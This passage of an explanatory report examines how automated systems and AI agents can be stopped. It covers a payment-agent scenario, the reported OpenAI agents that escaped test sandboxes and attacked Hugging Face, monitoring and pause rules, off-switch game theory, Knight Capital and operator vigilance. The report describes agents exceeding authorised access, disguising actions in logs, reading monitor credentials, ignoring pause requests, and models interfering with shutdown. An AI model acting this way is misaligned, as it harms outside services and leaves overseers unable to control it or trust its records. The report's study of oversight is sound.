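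All the cars relied on the same staff for backup, and the power cut made them all need help at once. Waymo promised changes to its emergency procedures and, according to Reuters' *Waymo vows to improve emergency response protocols after San Francisco power outage* (2025), software that would let its cars cross intersections more decisively. City supervisors questioned the company about the stalled cars at a hearing in March 2026. Cars that request help less often will block fewer streets, but Waymo will have to trust the software with decisions it used to refer to staff. During the power cut, the cars would have caused less trouble if they could have cleared the road before requesting help, but clearing the road was the wrong response after the Cruise collision.

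### Who backs up the backup

A machine that takes over from a missing operator needs some protection against its own mistakes. Boeing's MCAS, software that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX to prevent a stall, relied on a single sensor. In 2018 and 2019, faulty readings made it push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots were trying to raise it, and two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's redesigned version compares two sensors, acts only once each time the readings indicate a possible stall, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls.

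These changes made false activations rarer and less dangerous, and reducing the danger can matter as much as reducing the frequency. A hypothetical takeover system might be needed once per million flying hours and save a life in nine out of ten such cases. It also activates wrongly ten times per million hours. If one false activation in a hundred kills somebody, the system saves 0.9 lives per million hours and causes 0.1 deaths. If one in ten does, it still saves 0.9 lives but causes one death, so it does more harm than good.

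Limits such as the "do no harm" rule in Auto GCAS or the braking limit in Regulation 157 make a false activation easier to survive. A way to cancel the activation also helps, but the person who can cancel it may be the one who needs rescuing. Garmin worried about frantic passengers, so it gave them a touchscreen for talking to controllers, which keeps their hands away from the flight controls and the autopilot's disconnect button. Regulation 157 lets the driver override the car at any time, but the movement must be deliberate enough that a knee against the wheel doesn't trigger the override. An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to cancel a false activation, and a remote operator needs a working network to do so.

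Designers could add another computer to supervise the takeover system, but someone would have to check that one too, so eventually they have to rely on something with very little in it that can fail. Cirrus light aircraft carry a parachute for the whole aeroplane, which the company credits with saving 270 lives since its first real use in 2002. Using it doesn't require choosing an airport or lining up with a runway, but someone has to pull the handle, and deployment can't be undone. New Cirrus SR-series aircraft also come with Autoland.

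## Halting AI agents that run across many services

Unlike an aircraft with an unconscious pilot, an AI agent may be spread across several organisations. Its program may run on one company's server and its model on another's, while its actions take effect on the computers of banks, email providers and customers. Each organisation controls only its own part. Perez points out that stopping the agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere.

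### Six places to stop a payment agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent is a short program on a rented server. It passes invoices and emails to an AI model, which a developer runs in a data centre, and the model's replies determine which tool the program uses next. The tools connect the program to the company's email, accounts database and bank. The agent has also started a second copy of itself on another server to deal with overseas suppliers.

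At 10:00 one morning, a clerk discovers that the agent has acted on a forged email giving new bank details for a wholesaler. Since 8:00 it has submitted a £4,000 payment to a thief's account every three minutes. The bank holds each payment for two hours, so 40 payments are waiting and the first will leave at 10:03.

| Where to stop it | Who controls it | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
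| The model | Its developer | This customer's agents, or every agent that uses the model | A program that can switch to another developer's model |
| The tool interfaces | The company, its bank and its email provider | Actions through the blocked service | The agent's other tools |
| The program's server | The company, or the firm it rents from | This copy of the agent | The second copy, and tasks scheduled on other machines |
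| The model's servers | The developer or its cloud provider | The model on those machines | The same model on servers elsewhere |
| The chips | The data centre's owner, or the issuer of a chip licence if there is one | All work on those chips | Work on other chips |
| The power supply | The data centre's operator and the electricity company | The whole building, once any backup power runs out | Every other building, including the bank's |

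Only the bank can stop the waiting payments. If the clerk halts both copies of the agent at 10:01 and does nothing else, the thief still receives £160,000 by noon. If the clerk instead persuades the bank to freeze outgoing payments at 10:15, the thief gets only the first five, worth £20,000, even if the agent is still running. The agent has also sent its emails to suppliers, and the false bank details remain in the accounts database, where an employee paying the wholesaler by hand next week could use them.

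Shutting down the server that runs one copy of an AI agent may stop that copy only briefly, because a supervising program could treat the shutdown as a crash and start a replacement.

The developer can block the company's account, but only if someone at the developer answers the phone and believes the caller. Withdrawing the model affects everyone who uses it. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, but Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. According to Perez, it therefore withdrew both models from everyone, and global access did not return until 1 July.

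Stopping an agent by shutting down its chips or power supply affects even more bystanders, and the people who can do it know nothing about the wholesaler. This makes sense when the model is dangerous wherever it runs, but it is a poor way to stop one company's payment agent.

No organisation in the table can see everything the agent is doing. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this the "many hands" problem. It argues that European law mostly tries to solve the problem by making developers disclose information to the companies that use their models, and that this does not adequately deal with fragmented responsibility. In the payment example, the bank would not learn from the developer's manual, however complete, that it was about to pay a thief.

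### Who stopped OpenAI's agents

The Hugging Face incident involved many more agents, and it was much less clear who was responsible for them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in sandboxes when some of the agents reached the internet through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for ways to pass the test.

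METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had investigators at OpenAI for six days, but OpenAI's response was outside their scope. The account of who noticed what inside the company therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

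People at OpenAI noticed signs of trouble weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July incidents did not know about the board or understand its significance. According to OpenAI's longer technical report, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network on 27 June. Responders traced the scan to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

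On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed Artifactory, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. The responders took Artifactory offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt the service. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

Hugging Face noticed the attack through its own monitoring, which uses an AI model to separate real signals from routine noise. Its security team cut the agents' network access on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC that day, about 58 hours after the agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face production machine. The team could shut the agents out of Hugging Face, but it did not know whose they were and could not shut them down where they were running.

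At OpenAI, agents kept running and turned to the company's internal network. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory accounts. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later, and linked the tests to the Hugging Face attack the next day. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload using that family of models. On 29 July, it shut down one more version it had missed.

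On 27 June, staff had an alert, correctly identified its source and could have stopped the test, but decided not to. Two weeks later, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Faster detection would have helped, but it was not the main thing missing that day.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

At OpenAI, AI monitors read agents' written reasoning and actions for warning signs such as attempts to get around security, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. They can also end the activity sooner.

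The 30 minutes start when staff receive the page. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the monitors have up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after detecting something, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses the agent. If staff had followed this procedure on 19 July, they would still have paused the tests by 13:03 at the latest. By OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets at 14:43, took control of a host machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. An hour is much too long for the payment agent, which would submit another 20 payments, worth £80,000, in that time.

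The procedure might have made less difference on 27 June. The alert was accurate, so the rule, read literally, would have required a pause. But scanning a network is fairly normal in a hacking test, so staff might have called the alert a false alarm. The rule works only if "false alarm" means that the agent did not do what the monitor reported, or that somebody had specifically authorised the action. If it means that the behaviour seems understandable in the circumstances, staff can still dismiss the alerts that matter.

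OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says it used hindsight from the incident to make a monitor better at catching this behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, their success on the same incident is weak evidence of how they would handle a different one. Fortune says an AI model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motivations, a risk that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged.

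OpenAI is also building a dead-man's switch that would terminate tests automatically if the staff it pages do not respond within a short period. This is simpler than the company's longer-term aim of having software decide on severe cases by itself, because a missing reply is much easier to detect than a dangerous intention.

### What to do first

The clerk in the payment example needs a sequence of steps as well as a deadline. A sensible sequence is to revoke the agent's credentials, block its tools, stop its processes, preserve the logs, and then check and reverse what it did.

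Revoking credentials comes first because it also works on copies that nobody has found. If the second copy uses the same bank credentials, it loses access at the same moment. The company can usually do this without outside help and without knowing what went wrong, but it has to revoke everything the agent could use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued advice on agents in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC's list of what to revoke includes programs' access keys, permissions to act on a user's account, server login keys and open sessions.

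An agent may also have created its own credentials. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had set up. On 19 July, agents used a stolen signing key to issue themselves a new administrator pass. Cancelling that pass would have achieved little, because they could have used the key to issue another.

Blocking the tools cuts off any access that remains after the credentials are revoked, such as an open banking session. Here that includes asking the bank to freeze outgoing payments. This is urgent, so a second person should phone the bank while the clerk revokes the credentials. It is safer to block all connections and reopen the necessary ones than to close only the route the agent is known to have used. In early July OpenAI closed the vulnerable routes it had found, but the agents found another within two days of the rebuild. On 20 July OpenAI initially denied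 all outgoing network access to workloads in that research environment.

Once staff have revoked an agent's credentials or tool access, stopping its processes can wait a few minutes, because the agent can do little harm while they look for its copies. If they stop one copy first, any others still have working access to services such as a bank. But if revoking the credentials would take twenty minutes and stopping the program would take a second, staff should stop the program first. They also need to turn off any program that would restart the agent. Pausing a server is better than deleting it, because the agent's working memory may show what it was about to do.

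Staff should copy the logs before anyone cleans or rebuilds a server. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. Logs are more trustworthy if the agent could never write to them. In the OpenAI incident, METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined included actions that agents had disguised as other actions. All the examples it saw were small experiments, but an investigator who relied on such a log could look for the wrong damage.

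Staff should reverse the effects last because they need the logs to know what to reverse. They should compare the bank's records with the original invoices, restore the wholesaler's real bank details and tell suppliers to ignore the agent's messages. The bank can ask for payments already sent to be returned, but the thief may have withdrawn the money.

Somebody also has to decide when the agent can run again. Perez argues that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this decision. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after it opened the July incident, before its responders understood that agents had been sharing methods of escape. A company that halts its payment agent should at least establish how the forged email led to the change in bank details before letting the agent read more email.

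### Deciding who can stop it

The clerk can follow this order only if the company has prepared for it. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports the August advice that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" rapidly when an agent behaves unexpectedly. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also wants named people to be responsible for an agent's operation, with live monitoring and the ability to intervene.

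It also recommends giving each agent its own identity and, where possible, short-lived credentials. A separate identity lets the company cut off one agent without disabling the rest. At OpenAI, many research workloads shared one Artifactory credential, so revoking it would have affected all of them. Short-lived credentials limit the damage if the clerk forgets to revoke one.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports earlier NCSC guidance that teams should decide who can stop an agent before they deploy it. For the payment agent, this should include the clerk. If only the head of IT can revoke the agent's credentials, no one can do so while that person is on a flight. Letting a clerk stop the agent will cause some false alarms, but paying a supplier late usually costs much less than paying a thief.

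Researchers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 made interruptibility, the ability to halt an agent while it is working, one of ten principles for managing agents. They listed it separately from human oversight, which is a useful distinction because a person can watch an agent closely without being able to stop it. They also concluded that no single organisation can make agents safe, since developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects each control a part.

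In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), security agencies from five countries, including Britain and the United States, advise organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks. Paying a wholesaler's invoices may be one such task. Ordinary payment software that pays only into accounts a person has approved would not have acted on the forged email.

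### Keeping the halt out of the agent's reach

In controlled tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A halt therefore has to work without the agent's cooperation, through controls that the agent cannot reach.

Emailing the payment agent an instruction to stop does not meet this standard. The model might misread the message, or another forged email might tell it to continue. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent held back because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. A different agent complained that others had ignored its requests to pause.

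Putting the shutdown tool on another server is not enough if the agent can obtain the password. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A shutdown tool with its password in the same store would have been equally exposed. The company in the example should keep the credentials for halting the agent in a separate account that neither the agent nor its server can access. The bank's freeze is a good backup because it doesn't depend on the company's computers.

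Better-behaved agents would need halting less often. OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task turns out to be impossible. It also found that giving a model the instructions and surrounding software used in its public products could reduce attacks on outside infrastructure in the hacking test by a factor of more than 100. A company running a million tasks would still need a way to halt the few that go wrong.

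### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't withdraw the model the way Anthropic did in June 2026. The developer can remove the download page, but existing copies keep working.

For the payment company, an openly released model might make a halt simpler. If the company runs the model on its own machines, it controls the model, its servers and the agent's program, and has to call only the bank and the email provider. A halt is harder when the person running the model doesn't want to stop, because the developer has no account to block. The agent must then be stopped through the services it uses, the firms that host it, or the owners of the chips and the building.

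Services can defend themselves without knowing which model is attacking them. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents while still unsure whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an openly released one. But cutting off an agent protects only the service that does it, and an agent without a cooperative owner can move on to another target.

Open models also helped Hugging Face recover. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, safety filters blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an openly released model, and ran it on their own computers. A remote off switch for every copy of the model could have prevented this.

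A developer that keeps a model's weights private can recall the model, but not necessarily quickly. OpenAI had never released the research model behind most of the attack, and only a few of its staff used it. The company still took ten days from the alert on 19 July to find and shut down the last version from that model family.

### The trouble with "kill switch"

Perez objects to the term "kill switch" because it makes stopping sound like a purely technical problem. He separates four questions, of which a button addresses only the first: what can technically be interrupted, who has the authority to interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. He also proposes a legal duty to keep a working stop mechanism at every site where someone can halt an agent, and emergency powers to order the companies that run the infrastructure to stop one.

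In the payment example, suppose the wholesaler had phoned at 9:00 to say that the agent had sent it a strange email about new bank details. The wholesaler would have known more about the fraud than anyone at the company, but it had no authority over the agent. If the person who answered the phone had been able to act on an outsider's word, the agent would have stopped at 9:00, before the bank had released any of the money, rather than at 10:00.

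A switch can still do part of the job. The company could write a script that revokes the agent's credentials, blocks its connections and pauses both copies, and give the clerk a button that runs it. Staff would still have to phone the bank, judge the evidence and undo the damage. The term "switch" is risky because a company may install the button and never assign those other tasks. Treating every stop as an institutional decision creates the opposite risk of acting too late, since another ten payments would go out while a committee weighed the evidence until 10:30.

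## Whether people notice, decide and act in time

The payment company's stop button is no use until the clerk suspects something is wrong, and the clerk may not suspect it after watching the agent pay thousands of invoices correctly. Even someone who knows a job thoroughly can miss a fault, react too late, or hesitate to press the button. Psychologists have measured how attention lapses and how long people take to react. Hesitation is harder to study in a laboratory, but aviation and the stock market provide examples of the losses it can cause.

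### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, Britain's air force wanted to know why radar operators missed targets late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours. The hand jumped once a second, and 12 times in each half-hour it made a double jump, which the volunteers had to report. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

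The task was easy, and the volunteers knew that double jumps would keep coming. A control room supervisor, by contrast, may wait months for a real fault without knowing what it will look like.

People who only supervise a machine also tend to lose track of what it is doing. Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997) cites evidence that operators detect changes in a process faster and more reliably when they control it themselves. Very reliable automation can make the problem worse, because operators come to trust it completely. In 1987 the crew of an MD-80 airliner tried to take off from Detroit with the wing flaps wrongly set. They relied on an automatic warning that failed to sound, and all but one person aboard died.

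Kaber and Endsley also tested how much of a task the computer should take over, comparing ten levels of automation from manual control to full automation. Thirty students played a simulation in which they had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. Students eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They let the most boxes through under manual control, so keeping people busy does not by itself prevent mistakes. Each trial lasted only ten minutes, which is too short to show the decline that Mackworth measured.

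### How quickly drivers take over

Reactions are easier to time in self-driving cars. Most experiments measure takeover time from the car's request to take over, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average times in those studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds overall. A car at 130 km/h covers 98 metres in that time. Eriksson and Stanton's 2017 review of 25 studies found a similar average of 2.96 seconds.

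The drivers with the longest times may have been able to react sooner. In the experiment with the 19.79-second average, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had three seconds to take over and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. Drivers with time to spare may sensibly use it to check the mirrors or adjust their position before taking the wheel.

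The table gives some of the effects Zhang and colleagues found by comparing conditions within the same study. The figures for closed eyes and for warning types each come from five or fewer studies.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
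| Hands-free visual task, such as reading a mounted screen | 0.29 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual warning | 1.41 s faster |

Holding a phone delays a driver's response long enough for the car to travel another 48 metres at 130 km/h. Most of the delay may come from moving the hands, since a task on a mounted screen causes a much shorter one. Age made no consistent difference, even in a study that compared people in their twenties with people of about 70.

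Practice is a reason to distrust the averages. In 92 of the 129 studies, researchers tested the same people under several conditions, so many participants had already taken over at least once. A car owner may get the first urgent request after months of uneventful driving. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, so drivers could react more slowly than they would on a road. Zhang and colleagues trust the direction of such effects more than the exact number of seconds.

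Several studies found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Some experiments stop timing once the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees, which shows that the driver has a hand on the wheel but not that they have made a sound decision. Drivers also need to understand the traffic to take over effectively, and these reaction times mostly don't account for that.

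### The slowest drivers

UN Regulation 157 gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car normally starts to stop by itself. Reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and ten seconds apparently adequate. The average takeover time of under three seconds doesn't show that ten is enough, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and two groups with the same average can contain very different numbers of very slow drivers.

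Suppose two groups of drivers both take three seconds on average to react, with a standard deviation of one second in the first group and two in the second. Their times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail on the slow side, as human reaction times usually do.

| Time allowed | Drivers too slow, standard deviation 1 s | Drivers too slow, standard deviation 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1 in 24 | 1 in 8 |
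| 7 s | 1 in 360 | 1 in 22 |
| 10 s | 1 in 18,500 | 1 in 90 |

With ten seconds available, the more variable group misses the deadline about 200 times as often. In real studies, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and standard deviation of takeover times, so conditions that slow the typical driver probably also increase the number of extremely slow drivers.

Even the wider curve leaves out drivers who are asleep. If one driver in 200 had dozed off and would not wake, the first group would miss the ten-second deadline about once in 200 requests, some 90 times as often as the curve predicts. An experiment with 20 participants would probably include no such driver. If it did, there would be no takeover to time, and published averages generally omit people who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to decide how many seconds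 are safe. A longer warning helps slow drivers, but the car still has to be able to stop by itself in case the driver is asleep.

### Pilots who land anyway

People can also notice a danger in time and still not intervene. Airline policies require pilots to go around if an approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is still too fast or descending too steeply at a set height above the runway. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 96 per cent of approaches are stable, and pilots go around from only about 3 per cent of the unstable ones.

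These pilots are trained and alert, have full authority over the aircraft, and need only follow a rule that specifies what to do. Experience probably makes them less likely to follow it. Nearly all unstable approaches presumably end in an uneventful landing, so a pilot who has continued many times has good personal evidence that continuing is safe. But the Foundation studied 16 years of runway excursions across the industry, in which aircraft ran off the runway, and found that a go-around could have prevented 83 per cent of them.

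Pilots also have a reason to hesitate. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, which began in 2011 to find out why compliance was so poor, notes that go-arounds carry their own risks and that the industry should understand these before encouraging more go-arounds. An emergency stop on a small drill has almost no such risk. People will want to be more certain before using a riskier stop, and a pilot who waits for that certainty may have too little runway left.

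Bystanders are usually less passive than the riders who walked past the trapped man at Davis station. Perez cites a CCTV study in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But intervening in a conflict may come more naturally than looking for a stop button.

Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, the models detected no sign that anyone had stopped the system. This is limited evidence that people hesitate, because where a stop was possible but did not happen, the analysis mostly attributed this to a lack of legal authority or technical means. Incident collections also probably omit cases where someone stopped a system before it did harm.

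### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. In late July 2012, while Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent orders to the exchanges, a technician missed one. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A new type of order activated it. The old program was supposed to stop once it had traded the number of shares a customer wanted, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares without retesting the program.

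On 1 August, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Staff were at work throughout. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails naming the old program. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts, which had a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or sound an alarm, and the heavy trading delayed its figures.

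An automatic stop tied to the account's limit would have tripped within about a second, because the unwanted positions grew by nearly $150 million a minute on average. Even a limit a hundred times higher would have tripped in under a minute and a half. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

Staff spent the rest of the time diagnosing the fault while the system kept trading. The account combined trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from. At one point technicians guessed that the new software was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. New orders then activated the old program on those servers too.

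If Knight's staff had disconnected the system first, a wrong diagnosis would only have delayed them. But Knight had no procedures for staff to follow in such an incident, and the SEC concluded that its technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The order does not describe a ready-made stop control that staff declined to use, so the case is better evidence for deciding in advance when to stop than for human reluctance to stop. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings. The charges came under a market access rule that already required controls against erroneous orders.

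### When a fallible person's veto helps

A rule to disconnect at the first doubt would have suited Knight that morning, but a person who stops a system too readily also does damage. A designer therefore has to decide whether the system should wait for a person's approval at all. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot has three options:

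- Act immediately, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling its off switch.
- Switch itself off, which is worth zero.
- Propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

**Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)**

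where U is the value of the action to the human, π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of that value, and E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. If the human always judges correctly, Δ is never negative. The human allows the good actions and blocks the bad ones, so the robot gains information and loses nothing by waiting. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

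Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting immediately is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. With a perfect judge, waiting is worth 9, because the human blocks every harmful action. A person who judges correctly with probability q makes waiting worth

**0.9 × 10 × q − 0.1 × 50 × (1 − q) = 14q − 5**

Waiting is worth more than acting without supervision, which is worth 4, only if q exceeds 9/14, or about 0.64. If the person decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 2.

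The person can fail to block a harmful action or can block a good one, and a single probability doesn't distinguish these two mistakes. If the person blocks a share c of harmful actions and a share f of good ones, waiting is worth 9(1 − f) − 5(1 − c). Waiting is better than acting immediately if c is more than 1.8 times f.

| Supervisor | Harmful actions blocked | Good actions blocked | Value of waiting |
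|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 9.0 |
| Inattentive | 20% | 2% | 4.8 |
| Never presses | 0% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Nervous | 100% | 60% | 3.6 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 2.0 |

The inattentive supervisor is still worth having despite missing four in five harmful actions, while the nervous one does more harm than good despite catching them all. These values assume that waiting does no harm. A supervisor who blocked 3 per cent of harmful actions and no good ones would add only 0.15 to the value, so even a slight delay could outweigh that benefit.

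A person may also fail to answer. Suppose a perfect judge answers in time on 80 per cent of occasions. If the robot goes ahead when nobody answers, the expected value is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8. If it stops, the expected value is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. But if the harmful outcome were −100 instead of −50, acting without approval would be worth −1. Going ahead by default would then give 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7, so stopping would be better.

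Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. That seems reasonable for someone weighing a decision, but a supervisor who hasn't looked at the screen can miss a serious failure as easily as a minor one. Their example of a bad supervisor is a toddler alone in a self-driving car. Showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's estimate of what it should do is fairly reliable and the child's judgement is not.

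The same reasoning could lead a robot to disable its switch when an adult is in charge. If it is certain what the human wants and thinks the human might make a mistake, it has no reason to leave the decision to them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which uses a more realistic version of the game, also finds that with an imperfectly rational human, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot can be so unsure of itself that it constantly asks for approval and becomes too inefficient to be useful.

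### A stop that doesn't depend on the machine's estimates

In these games the robot uses its own estimates to decide whether to wait, and those estimates may be wrong. Suppose the real probability of harm in the example is 0.3, but the robot still estimates it at 0.1, and the person judges correctly 60 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that waiting is worth 14 × 0.6 − 5 = 3.4 and acting is worth 4, so it acts. In fact acting is worth −8 and waiting is worth −1.8, and switching off would have been better than either.

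Carey (2017) makes this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* with a series of games in which the robot's goal may contain a programming error. In the simplest game, a safe action is worth 1 point, and a risky action is worth either +2 or −50 with equal probability. In a tenth of games, a wrong sign in the code makes the robot count the −50 as +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. In 5 per cent of all games, that action loses 50 points, which lowers the average score by 2.5. The score in any game is at most 2, so the average is negative however well the person plays.

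Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to obey it. A faulty robot expects to gain up to 54 points by carrying on, so it ignores the command. The argument that a robot should welcome correction only holds if the robot interprets the correction properly, and this one doesn't.

Carey then supposes that the programmers force the robot to shut down on command, regardless of its calculations. The person orders the safe action first. A working robot obeys and scores 1. A faulty robot starts the risky action, so the person orders a shutdown and the game ends with a score of 0. The person can now get a positive average score, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

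This works only if every route to the risky outcome passes the point where the person can press the button, because a faulty robot takes any route that avoids it. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown, but a large reward makes even a working robot shut itself down instead of doing anything useful. He also considers a reward equal to what the robot would have expected from continuing. In theory the robot would then be indifferent to the button, but in practice a trivial gain, such as reusing the button's parts, would be enough to make the robot avoid it.

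He concludes that the stop should be a small, simple module whose code people can verify and which works even if the rest of the system has serious mistakes. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to damage or avoid the module. He thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one. Process engineers make essentially the same argument for giving a shutdown system its own sensor and valve, and it is just as convincing here.

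Even a separate stop still depends on the person. Carey's calculation assumes that the person always orders the shutdown in time. A faulty robot that nobody stops scores −24 on average, so if the person catches it with probability r, the average for the whole game is

**0.9 − 2.4 × (1 − r)**

The average becomes negative if r falls below 0.625. A robot that openly disobeys an order gives an unusually clear warning, so an attentive person might well stop it more often than that. If people stopped it as rarely as pilots abandon unstable landing approaches, the average would be about −1.4.

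## How unused skills decay

People who notice a fault in time and are willing to act may still handle it badly if they have not done the job by hand for years. In 1983 Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation creates this problem. Later research supports much of her argument, but some skills fade faster than others, and some of the people expected to take over never had the skills.

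### Bainbridge's argument

The argument starts with a designer who considers operators slow and unreliable and therefore automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not automate. In practice, they watch the machine and take over when it fails. Failures are rare, and taking over is usually difficult.

Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process and enough understanding to find out what went wrong. Operators used to get both from routine work, which the machine now does. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, overcorrects and makes the process swing back and forth. Without practice, operators lose their sense of how much to adjust and when. After years of watching, an operator may therefore control the plant like a beginner, just when it is behaving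 abnormally and needs better control than usual. Each overshoot also makes diagnosis harder, because the operator can't tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy.

Knowledge also fades unless people use it often. People learn how a plant behaves by trying something and seeing the result. Bainbridge thought that trainees taught only theory in a classroom would understand little of it and remember less. The supervisors of her day had mostly run their plants by hand before automation. She worried that the plants depended on those skills, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

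An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a picture of what the plant is doing at that moment, which no training can supply. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Without that preparation, even an operator with perfect skills would be at a disadvantage, so a botched takeover is not necessarily due to skill decay.

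### Accidents since 1983

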